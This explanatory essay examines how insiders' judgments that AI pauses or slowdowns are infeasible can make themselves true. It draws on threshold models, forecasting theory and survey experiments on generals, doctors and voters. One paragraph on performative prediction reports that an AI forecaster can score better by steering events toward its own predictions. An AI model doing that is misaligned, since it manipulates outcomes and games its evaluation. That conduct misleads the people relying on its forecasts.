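# How insiders' judgments of feasibility affect which AI policies become possible

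## What a feasibility judgment is and how it can make itself true

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". That is a feasibility judgment, a statement about whether people can adopt a policy, carry it out or keep to it, rather than whether the policy is desirable. Such judgments are common in arguments over AI policy, and the influential ones tend to come from insiders, meaning people whom audiences believe to have inside knowledge of a technology or trade, whether or not they have it. An insider can be a researcher, an executive or a general.

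Most listeners take a feasibility judgment as a forecast, and often it is a good one. But people who hear a forecast about their own conduct can act on it. If an expert tells legislators that a bill has no chance, they may stop working for it and so leave it with no chance. A belief that becomes true because people act on it is self-fulfilling. When a measure fails as an insider said it would, the result looks the same whether the insider's judgment was well informed or self-fulfilling.

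### What "unrealistic" can mean

Two measures that often come up in the AI debate are a pause, which halts the development of more capable AI for a time, and pacing, which deliberately slows development without necessarily halting it. Someone who calls either unrealistic may mean that it would not work, that it would require giving up too much, that others will not agree to it, or that "we" will not do it.

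These claims need different evidence. "It would not work" is a technical claim, for instance that inspectors could not tell who was cheating, and engineers can test it. "It would cost too much" combines an amount that an economist could estimate with an opinion about what is worth paying, so it is partly a judgment of desirability. "Others will not agree" is a claim about what other people think, and those people may be listening. "We will not do it" sounds like a forecast, but the speaker is announcing a decision they control. An executive who predicts that AI companies will never slow down is partly predicting their own behavior. Amodei's stated reasons are mostly about other people and enforcement: rivals would build the same systems nearly as fast, authoritarian states would carry on, and no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists.

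In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. The word "could" leaves open whether anyone would try, so we can distinguish two kinds of feasibility. Technical feasibility is whether a measure would work if people tried to carry it out. Political feasibility is how likely the relevant people are to adopt a measure and keep to it, given what they believe and want.

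The difference between political and technical feasibility matters because political feasibility depends partly on what people believe, and a judgment can change that. A judgment doesn't change how much computing power it takes to train a model. But technical judgments can also help make themselves true, more slowly, by affecting research budgets. If everyone accepts that a method of inspection is impossible, nobody pays for the research, and ten years later the method still does not exist.

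### Four routes from verdict to outcome

When an insider says that a measure cannot be done and the measure then fails, the judgment may not have contributed to the failure. If it did, it must have done so in one or more of four ways.

One way a feasibility judgment can affect policy is by informing people. An insider knows that a measure would fail and tells others, who drop it. The judgment has changed what people did, and may have saved them a lot of money, but it has not made itself true, because the measure would have failed anyway.

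Deference looks similar from outside, but listeners adopt the insider's position because of who holds it, without weighing the reasons. Political scientists call such a position an elite cue, meaning a stand by a prominent person or group that others use as a shortcut in forming their own. Using shortcuts is sensible, since nobody can check everything. But unlike an informed listener, a deferring one would have moved just as far if the verdict had been wrong. A voter may also accept an executive's word that a pause will never happen and still want one, so a change in belief about feasibility doesn't prove a change in support.

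A judgment that a measure is infeasible can also make itself true by reducing the effort people put into it. Campaigning takes time and money and can end a career, and it succeeds only if enough others join in. People who want the measure and think it would work may still give up once they conclude that nobody else will fight for it. They have changed a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe or support, though their opinion of the measure itself may stay the same.

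The agenda route needs the fewest people. A minister's adviser or a committee chair hears that an option is unrealistic and leaves it off the list. The option is then outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time and be taken seriously. No one votes on it and no pollster asks about it, so hardly any record of it remains, even though the public might have liked it.

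A single statement can affect a legislator in all four ways at once. The legislator may learn something true from it, trust the speaker somewhat too much, notice that colleagues heard it too, and decide to spend the session on another bill.

### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

Many insiders have a stake in what they judge feasible. A company that calls a slowdown impossible would usually lose revenue if one happened. Its statement is still evidence, but listeners should give it less weight than they would if the company had nothing to lose.

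Suppose a listener thinks a measure has a 50% chance of being feasible. An insider who has a stake in the outcome, and knows more than the listener, says "infeasible" of 90% of infeasible measures and 60% of feasible ones. Out of 200 such measures, half of them feasible, the insider would call 90 of the infeasible ones and 60 of the feasible ones "infeasible". Since 60 of those 150 measures are feasible, hearing "infeasible" should lower the listener's estimate to 40%. The insider would call the other 50 "feasible", and 40 of them are, so hearing "feasible" should raise the estimate to 80%.

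The convenient verdict should shift a listener's estimate by ten points and the inconvenient one by thirty. A claim that would harm the speaker's interests if people acted on it is a statement against interest, and it is stronger evidence because speakers seldom make such claims when they are false.

Calvert (1985), a political scientist, built a formal model of imperfect advice in which a rational decision-maker sometimes does best by seeking out slanted sources, even when slanted advice is no easier to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy: a leader can learn of dangers from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way they can't from a neutral adviser's. The numbers above can be compared with those for a neutral adviser who also makes 70 mistakes in 200 but splits them evenly between the two kinds. The last row of the table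 is for a listener who mistakes the interested insider for a disinterested one who is right 90% of the time.

| Who the listener hears | Chance the measure is feasible after "infeasible" | After "feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| Interested insider, correctly discounted | 40% | 80% |
| Neutral adviser with as many errors | 35% | 65% |
| Interested insider, mistaken for a disinterested one | 10% | 90% |

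A leader who will back the measure only if its chances exceed 70% gains nothing from the neutral adviser, because neither answer raises the leader's estimate that high. The interested insider's rare "feasible" does. The advantage reverses for a leader who will abandon the measure only if its chances are below 38%, because the neutral adviser's "infeasible" lowers the estimate below that threshold and the insider's does not. The table also shows the size of the error from misplaced deference, which is the gap between 40% and 10%.

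Lupia (2004) summarized the model that he and Mathew McCubbins used in their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, to explain when a listener should believe an interested speaker. A voter faces two options, and a speaker, who may lie, says which is better. The voter is unsure what the speaker wants and knows. Without outside checks, the speaker persuades only if the voter perceives that the speaker shares the voter's interests and knows which option is better. A chance that someone verifies the claim, a penalty for lying, or visibly costly effort by the speaker can substitute for these perceived qualities.

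The first of these checks works poorly for feasibility judgments. People who judge a measure feasible and try it find out whether they were right, but people who judge it infeasible drop it and never learn what would have happened. An insider who wrongly calls a measure infeasible is therefore much less likely to be found out than one who wrongly calls it feasible.

One simplification in the example is that its insider has fixed habits, whereas real advisers adjust to their audience. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may dismiss the *aligned* adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader dismisses the informed adviser instead.

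The example also has only one speaker. If five insiders with the same habits independently judged the policy infeasible, an estimate of about 12% would be justified, but if they were repeating one another, the estimate should stay at 40%, as it was with one speaker. Audiences can rarely tell whether insiders reached their judgments independently, and the judgments of people in one industry who read the same essays are probably only partly independent.

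### A legislature with two possible outcomes

A drop from 50% to 40% is a small, reasonable response to modest evidence. Whether it changes what happens depends on how people respond to one another, which is usually studied with the threshold model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains the model with the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, so a one-point change in one person's threshold would reduce the number of rioters from 100 to one.

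Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are at or below x. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The share stops changing when F(r) = r, which on a graph is where the curve F meets the 45-degree line.

Voting is one of the cases to which Granovetter applies his threshold model, partly because people do not want to waste a vote. In the natural version for a bill, legislators respond to the number of backers they expect, since they must often take a position before they can count the others. Suppose the bill needs the support of 51 of 100 legislators. Twenty will always back it, thirty never will, and fifty will back it if they expect at least 45 backers in all.

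If a public forecast says the bill will have 70 backers, it comes true, because the fifty join the twenty when they expect more than 45 backers, and the bill passes. A public forecast of 20 also comes true, because the fifty stay away. Suppose everyone expects 50 backers, which is enough for the fifty to join and the bill to pass with 70. If an insider then declares the bill hopeless and expectations fall to 35, it gets only 20 votes, even though nobody has changed their mind about its merits.

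The size of a drop in expectations matters less than where it starts and ends. If expectations had fallen from 80 to 50, a drop twice as large, the bill would still have had its 70 votes. A fall from 45 to 44 would have sunk it. An insider's remark can therefore be harmless one month and decisive the next, and studies that average over many situations may find a small effect even if some remarks decide the outcome.

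This result depends on the fifty sharing one threshold. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100, each additional expected backer would bring in half a real one, and an expectation of x backers would produce 20 + x/2. Only an expectation of 40 would be met exactly. From an initial expectation of 50, the count would fall to 45, 42.5, and then about 41 as legislators revised their expectations. After the insider's verdict, expectations would start at 35, and the count would rise to 37.5, 38.75, and then about 39. Support would approach 40 in both cases, so the bill would fail with or without the verdict. Expectations could change the outcome only if the vote came early. If members somehow expected at least 62 backers on the day, at least 51 would support the bill, though that support would shrink over the following weeks.

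Persuasion on the merits would rescue the bill in this second legislature. If six of its thirty firm opponents became firm supporters, the resting point would move from 40 to 52, because each convert brings in another member. Likewise, an insider who convinces some of the firm supporters, rightly or wrongly, that the measure would not work causes a lasting loss of about two votes for each supporter who becomes a firm opponent. So information and deference can have permanent effects in either legislature, while a verdict that only changes expectations has them only in the first.

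Two self-confirming outcomes can exist only if, somewhere between them, one more expected backer brings in at least one more actual backer. Thomas Schelling worked on the same kind of model at about the same time as Granovetter, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* gives the possibility of several equilibria as Schelling's main finding. The outcome depends on how widely thresholds are spread, and their average is a poor guide to it. Macy and Evtushenko, who returned to Granovetter's model decades later, credited it with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a cause to the distribution of that interest. In Granovetter's calculations for 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the spread widens, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

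This makes the model hard to apply. A legislator who stays silent may firmly oppose a bill or may be waiting for 44 colleagues to support it first, and outsiders can't easily tell which. People also give some others more weight. In another of Granovetter's examples, someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people join. If 15 of that person's 20 friends have joined and friends count double, the perceived share is 52.5%, which is enough. A verdict that reaches a legislator through close colleagues could therefore have more influence than its effect on the overall count would suggest.

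### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists encountered this problem long before AI. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions to them make them wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon (on election polls) and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on market prices) replied that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

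Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates their argument compactly. If P is the announced forecast and R(P) is the outcome after people have heard it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. At least one correct forecast exists if outcomes stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the case of a single number can be shown with a picture, because a line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pen must touch the diagonal.

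Whether any forecast can come true can depend on whether the vote changes smoothly or jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the fifty undecided legislators back the bill only if they expect *fewer* than 45 backers, perhaps because they step in when a cause looks endangered. Any forecast below 45 then produces 70 votes and any other forecast produces 20, so none comes true. If their thresholds are spread evenly instead, a forecast of about 47 comes true. Palacio-Vera calls people like these "hermits" and people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". Among hermits, "it will never happen" can rouse the supporters it was supposed to discourage. Among trackers, expectations fulfil themselves, and a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was available. To influence trackers, a forecaster needs credibility, which insiders have by definition.

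To use the 1954 result, a forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera doubts that any forecaster would know this. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

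For feasibility judgments, though, the harder problem is that more than one forecast can be correct. The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast but does not limit how many there are. In the legislature with the shared threshold, an insider who announces 20 turns out to be right, but so would an insider who announced 70, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast. An insider who chooses a forecast is also choosing the outcome, even if they think they are only describing it. A long record of correct pessimism therefore does not show that the optimists would have been wrong.

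Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes this precise with tools from machine learning. A forecaster who may randomize can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average and within many subgroups, however the predictions influence events, but the predictions may still be bad. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens about as often as the forecasts imply, but the chance of the event stays close to 50% every time. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would have moved that chance to 1% or 99%. The calibrated forecaster's average squared error, the usual measure, is 0.25, the worst possible result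 here, compared with 0.01 for either extreme forecast.

In the same example, a forecaster who wants the best score for accuracy should announce 0% or 100%, even though after announcing 0% the forecaster would privately put the chance at 1%. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about AI systems that make predictions, gives the general result. A fixed point is a prediction that equals the forecaster's beliefs after making it, and a forecaster can sometimes score better by making the world easier to predict. Insiders have reputations to protect and may be similarly tempted. "It will fail" is probably the safer extreme for a reputation, since a bill has to survive several stages to succeed.

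An insider can avoid picking an outcome by describing R instead of giving a single value of it. For example, "The bill gets 70 votes if members expect at least 45, and 20 if they do not" is correct whichever happens. This is a conditional statement, meaning one that specifies what would make a measure feasible ("possible if X") instead of giving a flat yes or no.

### Evidence that would tell the routes apart

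When a measure fails after an insider calls it infeasible, the verdict may have influenced the outcome by any of the routes, or not at all. Better evidence that the verdict worked by informing its audience would come from places where people tried the measure anyway. If it failed there for the reasons the insider gave, the audience learned something true. It is also evidence of this route if insiders who would gain from the opposite verdict agree, or if the audience changes its mind when someone refutes the reasons.

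Testing for deference requires an experiment. Researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same argument, attributed to different people or to no one, so any difference between the groups' answers is due to the speaker. They need to ask separately whether people think the measure can happen and whether they want it, since the first answer may change without the second.

To detect lost effort, researchers need to study people whose view of the merits has stayed the same. Asking their opinion is not enough, so researchers should measure actions that take some commitment, such as donating, signing in public or co-sponsoring a bill. They also have to change people's expectations, for example by telling a random half of the participants how many others support the measure, because simply comparing people with different expectations would mislead. Bartels (1985), in *Expectations and Preferences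 in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, used surveys from the 1980 American primaries and found that expectations influenced preferences, producing bandwagons. But preferences also strongly influenced expectations, and people thought their favorite more likely to win. A supporter of an AI pause who expects one to happen may likewise expect it because they want it.

In the agenda route, officials drop an option because an insider judged it infeasible. Drafts, minutes and memoirs can show that officials struck out the option, when they did it, and whose judgment they cited. If they dropped it before the insider spoke, the insider's judgment was at most an excuse. Steady public support for a measure that no committee ever took up would also be consistent with this route, though officials might have had other reasons for not taking it up.

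The best natural test of whether insiders' verdict was holding a measure back comes when they stop calling it impossible and start calling it possible, while the technology and the obstacles stay much the same. If support or official attention rises afterwards, that suggests the verdict had been holding the measure back. But an election or an accident may have changed the views of insiders and everyone else together, so the order of events in the few months around the reversal matters a great deal.

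## Generals, car makers and doctors: does the public follow those who know the trade?

Americans trust their military more than almost any other public institution, and few civilians can judge a military plan for themselves. If the public defers to insiders on anything, we would expect it to defer on war. *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) reports an experiment from the summer of 2012, in which the polling firm YouGov asked 5,500 American adults whether the United States should use force in real and hypothetical situations abroad. Some respondents first learned that military leaders favored the action, others that military leaders opposed it, and the rest learned nothing about the military's views.

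Military opposition lowered support for using force by an average of 7 percentage points, while military backing raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary by the think tank CNAS of a study it published. Republicans were influenced most. Respondents were told the military's position but not its reasons, so the shifts reflect simple deference. A 7-point drop would turn a 53% majority for a war into a minority, but 70% support would remain a clear majority.

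Opposition may count for more than support because people tend to give negative information more weight than positive information. *What Shapes Public Support for Climate Change Mitigation Policies?* (Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber, 2020) cites a large psychological literature on this tendency. If this explains the result, any insider's "no" should move opinion more than the same insider's "yes". But respondents may also have expected generals to favor using force, and so have learned more from generals who opposed it. If surprise is what matters, an AI executive who calls a slowdown impossible should move opinion less than one who calls it possible. The military experiment can't decide between these explanations, because both predict that generals' opposition will count for more than their support.

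*How the Military Influences the Public*, by the former CIA analyst Pillar (2013), criticized the study for failing to separate a general's opposition to a war from a judgment that it can't be won. Officers know better than anyone how long a mission would take, what it would risk and whether it could succeed. But Pillar thinks their opinion deserves no more weight than anyone else's on the diplomatic harm a mission would do, or on how much its goal matters to the country.

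Real generals make both kinds of statement. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) mention Colin Powell's opposition to air strikes in Bosnia in 1992, a position on policy, and Eric Shinseki's 2003 Senate testimony about troop levels in Iraq, which was much closer to a feasibility judgment.

In the 2018 article's experiments, which included nearly 12,000 interviews, opposition again moved opinion more than support did. The article also uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Military opinion worked mainly by changing whether respondents saw a mission as legitimate, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed. So the public seems to have followed the generals mostly on legitimacy, which according to Pillar is outside the generals' expertise.

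That finding is less secure than the effect of the cue itself, because the researchers randomized what respondents heard about the military, not what they believed about legitimacy or success. Someone who dislikes a war for other reasons will probably call it both illegitimate and hopeless. Still, the finding is a reason not to attribute all 7 points to hearing that something can't be done, since it suggests that only part of the effect, and probably the smaller part, came from lower expectations of success.

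### What expected success does to support

Expected success may still matter a lot when it changes for other reasons. Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006), in *Success Matters*, studied how many American deaths the public would tolerate in the Iraq war. Tolerance depended most on whether people thought the war would succeed, but also on whether they thought it was right, and the effect of each belief depended on the other. Using surveys from the 2004 election, Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq the vote*, also found that expected success mattered more for tolerance of casualties, but that people's choice of candidate depended more on whether they thought the war had been right.

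These results suggest that beliefs about whether a policy can work affect how much hardship people will accept for it more than whether they approve of it. That may be why expected success came second in the mediation analysis, where respondents were judging proposed wars that had not yet caused any losses. If the pattern holds outside war, people who hear that an AI slowdown can't work might still want one but become less willing to accept hardship for it.

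The Iraq surveys measured expectations and tolerance at the same time, so people may expect success because they already support the cause, a problem Bartels also found in the 1980 primaries. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, avoided this by assigning the odds of success at random. They asked 3,360 US citizens to consider an intervention in Esor, a fictional country whose government was threatening an ethnic minority. Respondents read that the American regional command had drawn up strategies, then compared five pairs of them. The strategies differed in their chance of success (50%, 65%, 80% or 95%), in how many civilians would die, and in how many members of the minority wanted the intervention.

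Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a strategy with a 95% chance of success than one with a 50% chance. Near-unanimous consent from the minority, compared with almost none, had the same effect. About 2,000 deaths among the minority made respondents 24 points less likely to choose a strategy. Respondents also rated each strategy from 1 to 5. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 95% added only about a third of a point to the rating, while consent added about half a point.

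The two measures look so different partly because a forced choice magnifies small preferences. Someone who finds one plan slightly better will pick it every time. Politics involves both kinds of question, and doubts about feasibility probably hurt a policy more when there is a rival option. A legislator who mildly doubts that a bill would work may still vote for it if the alternative is nothing, but drop it if a colleague offers a weaker bill that everyone calls realistic.

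Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a feasibility judgment, but it leaves out the most pessimistic judgments. Dill and colleagues offered no strategy with less than an even chance of success, partly because respondents might have found it unrealistic. If the effect were uniform across the range they tested, a ten-point fall in the odds would lower a plan's support by about four points in a head-to-head choice, but support could fall much faster as the odds approach zero. Every estimate also came from the military, so the experiment shows how people respond to a forecast they have little reason to doubt, but not how far they would discount the same forecast from someone with a stake in the outcome.

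### An industry that endorses its own phase-out

Car makers have a stake in whether governments ban cars that run on fossil fuels. In October 2018, Rinscheid and colleagues showed 1,520 US residents eight pairs of proposals for phasing out such cars in their state, and eight pairs on carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and burying it underground. Each proposal had a randomly chosen cost, timetable and endorser, among other features. The endorser was the Democratic Party, the Republican Party, Greenpeace or an industry group. For the phase-out, the industry group was the car manufacturers' alliance. Respondents also rated how much they trusted each endorser.

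Party endorsements had clear effects. Among people who trusted the Democratic Party, a Republican endorsement instead of a Democratic one lowered the probability of supporting a phase-out plan by 9 points, and by 12 points among those who trusted the party strongly. Among people who trusted the Republican Party, a Democratic endorsement instead of a Republican one lowered it by 6 points, and by 14 points among those who trusted the party strongly. The table gives predicted support among people who trusted only one of the two parties.

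| Policy and respondents | Support if Democrats endorse | Support if Republicans endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Car phase-out, trust only Democrats | 63.0% | 53.2% |
| Car phase-out, trust only Republicans | 37.3% | 47.6% |
| Carbon capture, trust only Democrats | 52.6% | 49.2% |
| Carbon capture, trust only Republicans | 25.6% | 29.7% |

Trust in the car makers' alliance made almost no difference to how people responded to endorsements, except that people who strongly mistrusted it preferred plans that Greenpeace endorsed. But people who trusted Greenpeace gave less support to plans that the car makers endorsed, and those who mistrusted Greenpeace gave more. Respondents seem to have seen the car makers as one side in a familiar argument and given them little credit for knowing about cars.

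This is odd, because a car maker that endorses a ban on most of what it sells is speaking against its own interest. Perhaps respondents suspected that any plan the industry liked must be weak. Or perhaps they didn't think about the endorser at all, since it was one line among several and they had sixteen pairs to get through. Rinscheid and colleagues say that a simpler experiment with a single proposal would probably have found stronger effects. In any case, ordinary listeners can't be relied on to allow for an adviser's bias, which they must do for a biased adviser to be useful.

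The experiment also didn't test how people respond when an industry opposes a proposal, because every proposal had an endorser and the results only compare endorsers with one another. A warning from car makers that their factories could not switch in time might have moved more people than their approval did, just as the generals' opposition moved more people than their approval.

Switching the endorsing party changed support for carbon capture by about 3 or 4 points, compared with about 10 for the car phase-out. The researchers had expected people to rely more on endorsements for carbon capture, because only 19% of respondents were sure they had heard of the technology before. Rinscheid and colleagues suggest that people may need to know a certain amount about a subject before an endorsement can influence them much. If so, an insider's judgment of an obscure policy may have little effect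 on most of the public, however much weight officials give it.

### What the public thinks doctors think

People can defer to a profession only if they know what its members think, and often they don't. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. On average, the Czech public guessed 61% and 57%, and the most common guess for both was 50%. The researchers suspect that news coverage contributed to this misperception, because journalists who want to seem balanced give skeptical doctors as much time as supportive ones.

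On March 15, 2021, researchers showed the survey results, in three charts, to a random half of a sample of 2,101 Czech adults, while the other half saw no charts. Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts gave estimates of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines that were 5 percentage points higher than the other group's, and estimates of the share willing to be vaccinated that were 6 points higher. These increases closed less than a fifth of the gap between the public's guesses and the doctors' actual answers.

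The charts also changed behavior. Most of the sample could not get a vaccine until weeks or months later, but from July, when every adult could get one, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose (3.5 to 4.4, depending on the statistical controls). The difference held until the study ended in late November. Since 70 to 75% of the comparison group got vaccinated anyway, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13 to 16%. Respondents reported their own vaccinations, but when a different polling firm asked the same people, only two who had reported a vaccination in the main survey said they had not had one.

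Like the experiment with the generals, the one by Bartoš and colleagues changed what people knew about insiders' opinions without giving them new medical evidence, but its message described thousands of insiders instead of a few leaders. A four-point change in behavior is large for a five- or six-point change in belief. The charts may have done more than correct beliefs about doctors' opinions, for example by reminding people that their own doctor would probably recommend the vaccine. Beliefs may also have partly reverted before the researchers measured them.

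The doctors were vouching for a vaccine, not judging whether a policy was feasible. The size of the public's mistake is the finding that carries over most easily, since Czech adults thought doctors were divided when they nearly all agreed. The opposite mistake seems just as possible. If a few prominent insiders call a measure impossible and those who disagree stay quiet, the public may assume the whole trade thinks it is impossible. A survey of the trade would then correct the public's belief without any insider having to change their mind.

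### Fading effects and rival messages

The surveys on generals and car makers measured opinion soon after people saw the cue, so it is reasonable to worry that the effects would have vanished within weeks. Bartoš and colleagues say that most experiments that correct people's beliefs about others find substantially smaller effects after a delay.

Their own result is the best evidence against assuming that such effects always fade. It lasted partly because nobody can undo a vaccination. But the comparison group also failed to catch up over several months, despite government campaigns, restrictions on the unvaccinated and a severe wave of infections in November. In September and November, people who had seen the charts were also about 4 percentage points more likely to want a booster, a decision they still had to make. The researchers think the message may have lasted because it reduced a complicated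 subject to one fact that was easy to remember. The claim that a policy can't be done is even simpler, so it might last for the same reason.

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a different result from studies of the same subject in December 2021. People who perceived more scientific agreement were much more likely to support vaccination, but telling people about that agreement did not increase their support. The timing may explain the difference. In March most Czech adults still had to decide whether to get vaccinated, while by December vaccines had been freely available for months in many countries, and doctors had probably persuaded most of the people they could. If that is right, insiders influence opinion most while a question is new. The Czech result may also have been unusually large.

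The effect of a feasibility judgment on public opinion sometimes only has to last until a vote. Insiders can also repeat the judgment every week, which no survey experiment does.

Rival messages are a more serious problem, because the respondents in 2012 heard only the military leaders' views. In 2003, civilian leaders at the Pentagon publicly disparaged Shinseki's estimate of how many troops Iraq would require, and the invasion went ahead. Pillar calls this an egregious case of civilians overruling officers on a military question.

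An insider's message seems less likely to survive that sort of opposition the further the political parties have already taken sides. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on international issues, including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. Where the parties were least divided, every message tested could shift opinion, even one from unnamed experts or from experts on the opposing side. Where the parties were furthest apart, only messages attributed to a party had any effect. The climate experiment fits this pattern, since party endorsements mattered and the car makers' hardly did. Carbon capture was unfamiliar but still divided the parties. Even with their own party's endorsement, people who trusted only Republicans gave it 23 points less support than people who trusted only Democrats.

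Insiders therefore have the best chance of influencing the public's view of feasibility before the parties adopt positions. After that, a party leader will probably have more influence than the insider on the party's own supporters, regardless of who is right about the facts. Only experiments with AI executives as the source can show whether they resemble the generals or the car makers.

Generals' views may carry more weight with the public than they used to. In the late 1990s, about 30% of both Republicans and Democrats strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on the use of force. By 2021, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, this had fallen to 15% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) finds that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq widened the gap between public confidence in the military and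 in elected officials. Neither war went as its planners had forecast, so the public's willingness to defer to a group of insiders evidently depends on more than how well things turn out.

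## Electability and carbon taxes: does believing others will not agree lower support?

The generals and doctors influenced people who trusted their knowledge of war or medicine. Insiders can also discourage people by changing what those people expect of one another. The best-studied example is Democrats who wanted a woman to become president in 2020 but planned to vote for a man.

In *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership* (2022), Corbett, Voelkel and colleagues define pragmatic bias as withholding support from members of a group because their success seems difficult or impossible. Someone can have this bias while thinking highly of the group. The paper reports six studies of likely Democratic primary voters, with 7,895 participants in all.

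In the first study, researchers surveyed 984 people from a probability sample of registered voters. Of these, 76% thought a woman would find it harder than a man to beat Donald Trump, and 8% thought she would find it easier. Those who expected it to be harder mostly blamed other people. Among them, 91% said many Americans were not ready to elect a woman and 77% expected biased media coverage, while only about a quarter thought women lacked the necessary experience or toughness.

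Respondents also named the candidate they would vote for and the one they would most want as president if that person were guaranteed to win. People whose favorite was a woman were 13 percentage points more likely to switch to a candidate of the other gender than people whose favorite was a man. Among those who preferred a woman, people who thought women less electable switched more often. The least prejudiced voters may be the most affected. *The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates*, a study of Japan, cites American research on the gap between voters' preferences and their expectations. In that research, the difference in this gap between female and male candidates was largest among voters who scored low on sexism.

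These are only correlations, but the second study, with 590 people, included what looks like an unplanned experiment on question order. Respondents were asked whom they would make president if their vote alone decided it, whether Joe Biden or Elizabeth Warren was more likely to beat Trump, and which of the two they would vote for. On a 100-point scale, intended support for Warren was about 6 points lower when the question about beating Trump came first than when the one about personal preference did. It was only 3 points lower than when the voting question came first, a difference that could have been chance.

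The researchers only made these people think about winning before they said how they would vote, and gave them no new information about Warren's chances. If the same thing happens in politics, a committee that discusses whether a bill can pass before discussing whether it is good may end up less favorable to it, even if nobody says anything untrue.

### What others think and what they will do

The obvious remedy for pragmatic bias is to tell people that others are more willing than they assume. Corbett and colleagues tested this with 1,385 participants in their third study. One group saw the true share of voters who said they were very or extremely ready for a woman president (52.5%). Another saw a false figure of 15.7%, and a control group read general information about the election.

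People who saw the true figure came to believe that more Americans were ready for a woman president. But they did not think Warren was more likely to beat Trump, and they were no more likely than the other two groups to intend to vote for her. The true figure was only a slim majority, which may not have encouraged them much. They may also have thought that voters who say they are ready for a woman president could still be put off by hostile coverage or a brutal campaign.

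In the last three studies, with 4,936 participants, the message was about election results instead of attitudes. Some participants read a summary of research showing that women who run in American general elections win as often as men. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for each of several candidates. Female candidates' share of the total ratings was 3 percentage points higher among those who read the summary than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 4 points.

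When participants had to name a single candidate, the summary increased the share who chose a woman by 6 points in the fourth study and 10 in the fifth, but by less than 1 in the sixth. The larger figures are probably too high, because the sixth study was the largest of the three, the only one with a nationally representative sample and the only one preregistered. When 1,066 participants from the fourth study answered again about a month later, those who had seen the summary were still almost 6 points more likely to choose a woman. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the difference in ratings was no longer significant.

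Corbett and colleagues conclude that people need to believe others will act, not merely that others approve. That fits the threshold model, in which people respond to how many others they expect to join. But the beliefs about electability that the researchers measured accounted for less than half of the effect on ratings. Evidence that women win elections may also have persuaded some readers that women make good candidates. The 3 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of changing expected success in these experiments.

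### Polls about policies

A citizen can support any number of policies at once, whereas candidates compete for a single office. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested whether poll results change support for policies. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: troop reductions in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. Later in the survey, each respondent saw a randomly chosen figure for public support, between 20% and 80%, and answered again.

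People who saw 80% ended up about 8 points more supportive than people who saw 20%. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, but smaller and not statistically significant for the other two policies. Free trade divided the parties least, and more people started near the middle of the scale on that issue. Guisinger and Saunders similarly found that expert messages work best where the parties have not taken opposite sides.

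An 8-point response to a 60-point difference is too weak to make a poll self-fulfilling. At that rate, a poll that overstated support by ten points would raise real support by about 1.4 points. If the next poll reported that gain, support would rise by another 0.2 points, and the process would soon stop. Support may still respond more steeply somewhere in the range, which would be necessary for there to be two self-confirming outcomes, but a sample of 234 people is too small to show it.

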